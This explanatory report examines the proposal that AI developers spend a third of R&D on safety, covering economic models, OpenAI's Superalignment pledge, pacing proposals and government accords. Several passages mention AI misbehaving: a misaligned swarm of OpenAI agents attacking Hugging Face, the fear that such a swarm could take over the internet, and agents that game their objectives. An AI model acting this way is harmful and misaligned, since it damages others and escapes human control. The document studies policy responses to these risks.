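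Auditors could catch some of the relabelling. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies log every computing job and publish descriptions of a random sample of the projects they class as non-capabilities work, for example 30 of them. With further safeguards, they think auditors could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to mislead. If that means 6% of all compute, the error is small compared with a target of a third but large compared with the share Anthropic reports today.

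### What economic models say about the number

Economists have tried to calculate how much safety is worth buying. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, treats spending on AI risk like any other spending that saves lives. A society should keep spending until the last dollar does as much good by reducing the risk as it would through ordinary consumption. This gives a simple condition:

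spending on risk ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones first uses cautious values: an effectiveness of 0.01, a 1% risk of extinction, and a life valued at 180 years of average consumption, which corresponds to the $10 million that US agencies commonly use. Multiplying these gives 1.8%.

The full model gives much larger numbers. Its baseline assumes a 1% chance of extinction over the next decade, and that spending can eliminate at most half of that risk. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the part that can be eliminated. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones counts only people alive today in this baseline, and the best spending level rises to 29.5% of GDP if he also counts a future population as large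 as the present one.

Jones then ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs. In 33% of them it was zero, because the risk was low, spending did little to reduce it, or both. Under the baseline assumptions, it also falls to zero if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%.

These figures are shares of GDP, so they can't be compared directly with a share of AI R&D. A third of AI R&D would equal 1% of GDP only if total AI R&D reached 3% of GDP. Below that level, the best level of spending in most of Jones's runs is higher than the one-third proposal would provide, though in a third of the runs it is zero. The result depends heavily on how effective the spending is, for which Jones has a wide range but no estimate. He also notes that AI companies impose large costs on others and asks whether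 a tax on AI chips should fund safety research.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar conclusion from a different calculation. They find that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption each year, even with risk estimates near the bottom of the experts' range. But their comparison assumes that the payment guarantees a good outcome. Real research can't guarantee that, so the 10% is closer to an upper limit on what safety is worth than to a recommended budget.

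Gan models how a single company should divide its compute, which is closer to the proposal. The model covers an 18-month period in which AI advances from automating coding to surpassing the top human experts. At the start, capabilities research gets 50% of compute, safety 5% and customers 45%. If nothing changes, the company has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe, which Gan defines as a permanent loss of human control over AI. Gan takes that figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and also tries 25%.

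In the model, safety research builds up knowledge that reduces every later danger, so early work protects for longer. Gan first leaves capabilities research unchanged and takes the extra compute for safety from customers, who may lose up to 11.5% of the value of their services over the period, or about two months' worth. Giving safety a constant 14.8% of compute lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. The chance falls to 51% if the company starts with more than a third of its compute on safety and cuts that share back to 5% once AI is halfway to the endpoint. From a starting risk of 25%, the best plan of this kind reaches 14%. In both cases, the best plan removes about half of the total hazard that builds up over the period.

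Gan's percentages are shares of all compute, including what serves customers, whereas the one-third proposal covers only R&D. Excluding the compute that serves customers, the constant plan gives safety 23% of R&D compute, while the better plan starts above 40% and ends at 9%. Giving safety a constant third of R&D compute without cutting capabilities research would take 25% of all compute, and customers would receive about a quarter less than they otherwise would, by Gan's way of valuing services. The model therefore gives some support to a share of roughly a third, particularly early on, but a fixed third is not its best policy. The size of the share also depends on how much customers are allowed to lose, which Gan chose rather than derived.

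The fall in risk depends on assumptions too. Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk from 75% to 40%, and acknowledges that this makes safety research productive. Compute has diminishing returns, so doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth. Gan also assumes that the danger ends when AI reaches the endpoint, because AI still under human control could by then help align its successors.

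Gan's model can also help decide whether the resources for safety should come from capabilities research, a question Bengio and colleagues leave open. In Gan's baseline, almost all of them can come from compute that would otherwise serve customers, because also slowing capabilities research would lower the risk by less than one percentage point. But if capabilities research takes more than 64% of compute, cutting its compute causes little delay, and under Gan's model it is better to take the compute from there. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers, but that includes free users and the company's internal use, so the research share could still be below 64%.

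Gan also estimates how much a regulator loses by fixing a constant share before anyone knows how well safety research works. If safety work does not advance capabilities, the loss at the baseline budget is at most 0.15 percentage points of catastrophe risk, and it stays within 1.13 points when Gan varies the budget and other assumptions. If safety work might advance capabilities, the loss can reach 5.9 points in the baseline. The loss is larger because safety work that also speeds up AI costs customers less, so a regulator who knew about the overlap could have required more of it.

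## How critics, companies and governments responded

Early press coverage of the 2023 draft emphasized the one-third proposal most. The Reuters report, *Nobel laureate among group of top scientists to pen letter* (Mukherjee, 2023), opened with it, and VentureBeat listed it first among the draft's proposals. When the Science paper came out seven months later, the authors' own publicity was mostly about governments. The title of Oxford's press release addressed world leaders. The Seoul summit was about to open, which probably explains some of this change.

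Within a week of the draft, a second group called for the same one-third share. In October 2023, Bengio, Yao, Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, invited scientists from China and the West to Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. In a joint statement, reproduced in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), the group called on leading developers to make "a minimum spending commitment of one third" of their R&D budgets to AI safety. It also called on government agencies to fund academic and non-profit research on safety and governance "in at least the same proportion".

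The Oxford group's request is narrower than the Science paper's because it leaves out "ethical use". The Chinese version is narrower still and refers to safety research. A company that spent a third of its AI R&D budget on removing bias from a hiring tool could satisfy the paper's request but would have trouble satisfying the Oxford group's. The group's statement does not explain the figure either. Six of its 19 signatories also co-wrote the Science paper, so it is not independent support. It does show that senior Chinese scientists, including the chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, were willing to endorse a specific number.

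### Objections and replies

Most of the well-known objections are to the authors' general views on AI risk, and only some also apply to the budget proposal. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton and was then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that current AI risks did not need such urgent measures, VentureBeat reported. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, also disputed the extreme risks.

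"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" is compatible with LeCun's view of the systems of 2023, because its argument is about more capable systems and about how long research and legislation take. The disagreement is over whether society will see the danger early enough to respond. The hacking incidents of 2026 can be used as evidence for either side. They happened before developers had learned to prevent them, which is what the paper warned about. But in the best-known case, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, according to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*). A sceptic could call that a timely warning.

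A reader who agrees with LeCun still has reason to support part of the proposal, because work on robustness, bias and protection against hackers is worth funding whether or not AI could cause a catastrophe. The sceptic's objection is to the size of the one-third share and to spending much of it on loss of control.

Other critics complained that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms that AI already causes. Bengio and colleagues reply that society must deal with both kinds of harm, which often share causes. That is a fair answer about attention, but it helps less with deciding how to divide the money. The third of AI R&D spending they call for covers present and future harms together, so a company could spend all of it on one kind and still comply.

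In November 2026 the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan called societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. The Science paper includes resilience among its nine research areas, so a funder who agrees with Kapoor could meet the one-third proposal largely by funding resilience work. The two groups differ more over what resilience can achieve. Bengio and colleagues think defenders will eventually need powerful AI systems and will have to make them safe first. Many defences, such as keeping offline backups or replacing outdated hospital software, don't depend on safe AI. Bengio's argument is strongest for attacks that move too fast for people to respond.

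Mukherjee reports that some companies had answered earlier warnings, including the call for a six-month pause, by citing high compliance costs and disproportionate liability. Russell called this ridiculous and said there were "more regulations on sandwich shops than there are on AI companies". His comparison shows that AI was lightly regulated in 2023, but not that the new rules would be cheap. The paper answers the objection better by limiting its strict requirements to frontier systems, and liability to harms that a developer could have foreseen and prevented.

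Amodei argues in his essay that slowing AI down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the day could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He likened studying their alignment to prepare for later systems to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Amodei was discussing a pause, and Anthropic was already funding safety research at the time. But if he is right, an extra dollar of alignment research bought much less in 2023 than it does now, and the best time to spend a very high share on safety came after the Science paper.

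How much this matters depends on how well findings carry over from weak systems to strong ones. Some have carried over. Simple systems such as the coin-seeking game agent and the exploited Go programs showed failures that researchers still worry about in frontier models. Methods have carried over less reliably. For example, a technique that Claude agents developed on small models gave no measurable gain on a production model. Gan's finding that early safety work protects for the longest time depends on the knowledge keeping its value, so it would be weaker if Amodei's comparison holds.

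### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI made a similar commitment in July 2023, before the draft appeared. It set up a team called Superalignment, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people. The company promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever's departure became public in May 2024, and Leike resigned on 17 May, three days before Science published the paper. OpenAI then told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team. In *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes reports that the company said it had moved the researchers into its wider research arm. Holmes still thought critics had good reason to doubt that safety would get enough priority there.

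In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, published in Fortune on 21 May, Kahn (2024) reported that the company's Superalignment team had never received anything close to that share, citing about half a dozen anonymous people familiar with the team's work. Researchers could request extra chips between OpenAI's quarterly reviews of compute budgets, but the sources said senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. Leike supported part of the account under his own name, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The sources disagreed about when the problem started. Most said it worsened after Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023, while one said it had existed from the beginning.

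OpenAI did not respond to Fortune. Later in 2024 it told US senators that the 20% had always been meant for safety work across the company, not for a single team, and that it was upholding the commitment. The original announcement partly supports this, because it said many teams would contribute. But it reserved the compute for aligning superintelligent AI, a much narrower purpose than safety in general. OpenAI also gave the senators no figure for the compute it had used, so its answer did not contradict Kahn's sources on the amount.

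The wording makes it hard to say what a breach would look like. One of the sources told Kahn that the team never learned whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or perhaps 1% or 2% in the first three with most of it in the fourth. These readings differ enormously in a growing company. Suppose that a company has 100 units of compute in the year of the pledge and that its total then doubles every year, so that it uses 1,500 units over four years:

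| Reading of the pledge | Safety compute in years 1 to 4 | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of each year's total | 20, 40, 80, 160 | 20% |
| 20% of the original amount, every year | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 5.3% |
| 5% of the original amount, every year | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 1.3% |
| 1% of the original amount for three years, then the rest | 1, 1, 1, 17 | 1.3% |

A casual reader would probably assume the first reading, but the words "secured to date" rule it out. Under the last reading, safety would get only 0.4% of the company's compute in the first three years, and nobody could prove a breach until the four years were over, which for OpenAI would be July 2027.

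A usable commitment has to state what total the percentage applies to and over what period, and someone outside the company has to be able to check it. The one-third proposal defines the total better than OpenAI's pledge does, because a share of the R&D budget grows with the budget, but it sets no period and names no one to check compliance.

The Superalignment team's experience also suggests that a company setting aside a percentage of its resources for safety must give someone the authority to spend it. The team had to compete for chips every quarter, and Kahn's sources said that after Sutskever left, nobody remaining on the team had enough standing to argue for them successfully.

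### From a share of the budget to the pace of development

By 2026 the debate had moved towards slowing capabilities research. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Amodei had signed July's *Pacing the Frontier* statement. In September, Amodei wrote that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough, and that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that prevention could keep up.

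He gives two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He also feared that a swarm as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months.

Reserving a share of R&D for safety does little to slow capabilities research when budgets grow quickly. The company in the previous section, which raises its safety share from 6% to a third by moving money, cuts its capabilities spending by 29%. If its budget doubles every six months, as Anthropic's compute spending did, capabilities spending returns to its old level in three months. It then grows as fast as before, about three months behind where it would have been. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk. Spending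 a third of the budget on safety would fund far more safety research during that time, but it would not delay those models by a year or two.

His essay proposes three steps. First, frontier companies would give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing, employee-like access to check safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the embedded evaluators have started work. Evaluators with such access could also check a company's safety share, which nobody outside OpenAI could do in 2023.

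The second essay, from November, describes some steps Anthropic has taken alone to slow down. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model against theft and improve its alignment. The company will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for capabilities research. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both measures are voluntary, and Anthropic could drop either if a rival pulled ahead.

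*How to pace the US frontier*, published by the AI Futures Project in August 2026, proposes that the US government require frontier companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research. The safety quota would start at about 5%, and the group would adjust the rules before raising it.

These percentages apply to all of a company's compute, while the one-third proposal by Bengio and colleagues applies only to R&D spending, so they are much stricter than they look by comparison. Once 70% goes to customers and 25% to safety, only 5% remains for capabilities research, and safety takes five-sixths of R&D compute. Anthropic reported using 6% of its R&D compute for safety. If R&D takes 55% of a company's compute, as in Gan's baseline, that is about 3.3% of the total, and it would have to rise by half to meet even the starting quota of 5%.

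The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capabilities, and doubts that a regulator could separate them. It would instead require companies to publish everything they do with the safety quota by default, including results and code, with approved exceptions for details such as a model's architecture. A company that used the quota for capabilities research would pay for all of it and share the benefit with every competitor. Auditors would then mainly have to check that the work had been published, which is much easier than judging whether it counts as safety research.

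The group acknowledges that publication has its own drawback. A company won't want to use its best production code in experiments it has to publish, so its safety researchers may end up studying less relevant systems. That could weaken the kind of work that looks most valuable in 2026, such as testing alignment methods on an early version of a frontier model. As an alternative, the group suggests letting auditors judge what counts as safety research and estimate how much the company gains from any capabilities insights. This protects trade secrets but brings back the problem of classifying research.

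The group would prefer limits on risk to quotas, because a constant percentage slows AI mostly while it is still fairly weak, but slowing down matters most when systems are close to surpassing people. Independent assessors would estimate the risk each company creates, and companies would have to stay below a limit, such as a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per month. A company could then move fast when it had good evidence of safety, and would have a reason to choose safer designs. But companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a hostile government could use the estimates to punish a company it disliked. The group also admits that such a limit may not encourage long-term safety research, because it rewards reducing near-term risk. A quota funds that research directly, so the two policies could work together.

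A common objection to any rule that binds only American companies is that China would catch up. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads by four to eight months in raw capabilities. It also estimates that China would need about a year to close the gap if American companies stopped altogether, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. By those estimates, American companies would keep their lead if they lost three months by spending a third of their AI R&D budgets on safety, though the delay would use up most of a four-month lead.

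### What governments have adopted

Governments have adopted some of the paper's proposals, mostly those on disclosure and testing. The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. California's 2025 law, SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Neither law requires developers to obtain a licence before training a frontier model or to devote a minimum share of their spending to safety.

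The US federal government relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, an internal team checks that this monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board oversees everyone involved.

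The outside auditor fits Bengio and colleagues' wish for scrutiny by people who don't work for the developer, but the rest of the arrangement is far from their programme. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, lists "police yourselves" among the day's terms. Bengio and colleagues expected a careful company to lose ground to a careless one unless the law bound both. An accord signed by six large competitors eases that fear a little, but it creates no legal requirements, so a company that breaks its word risks mainly its reputation.

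None of the four layers concerns how much a company spends on safety, so a company with a small safety budget could satisfy all of them if its controls worked. According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. In his November essay, Amodei asks Congress to go further by requiring risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and limits on the speed of development. Lotz reports that Amodei wants any federal law to be mainly a minimum standard, leaving states free to set stricter rules in most areas.
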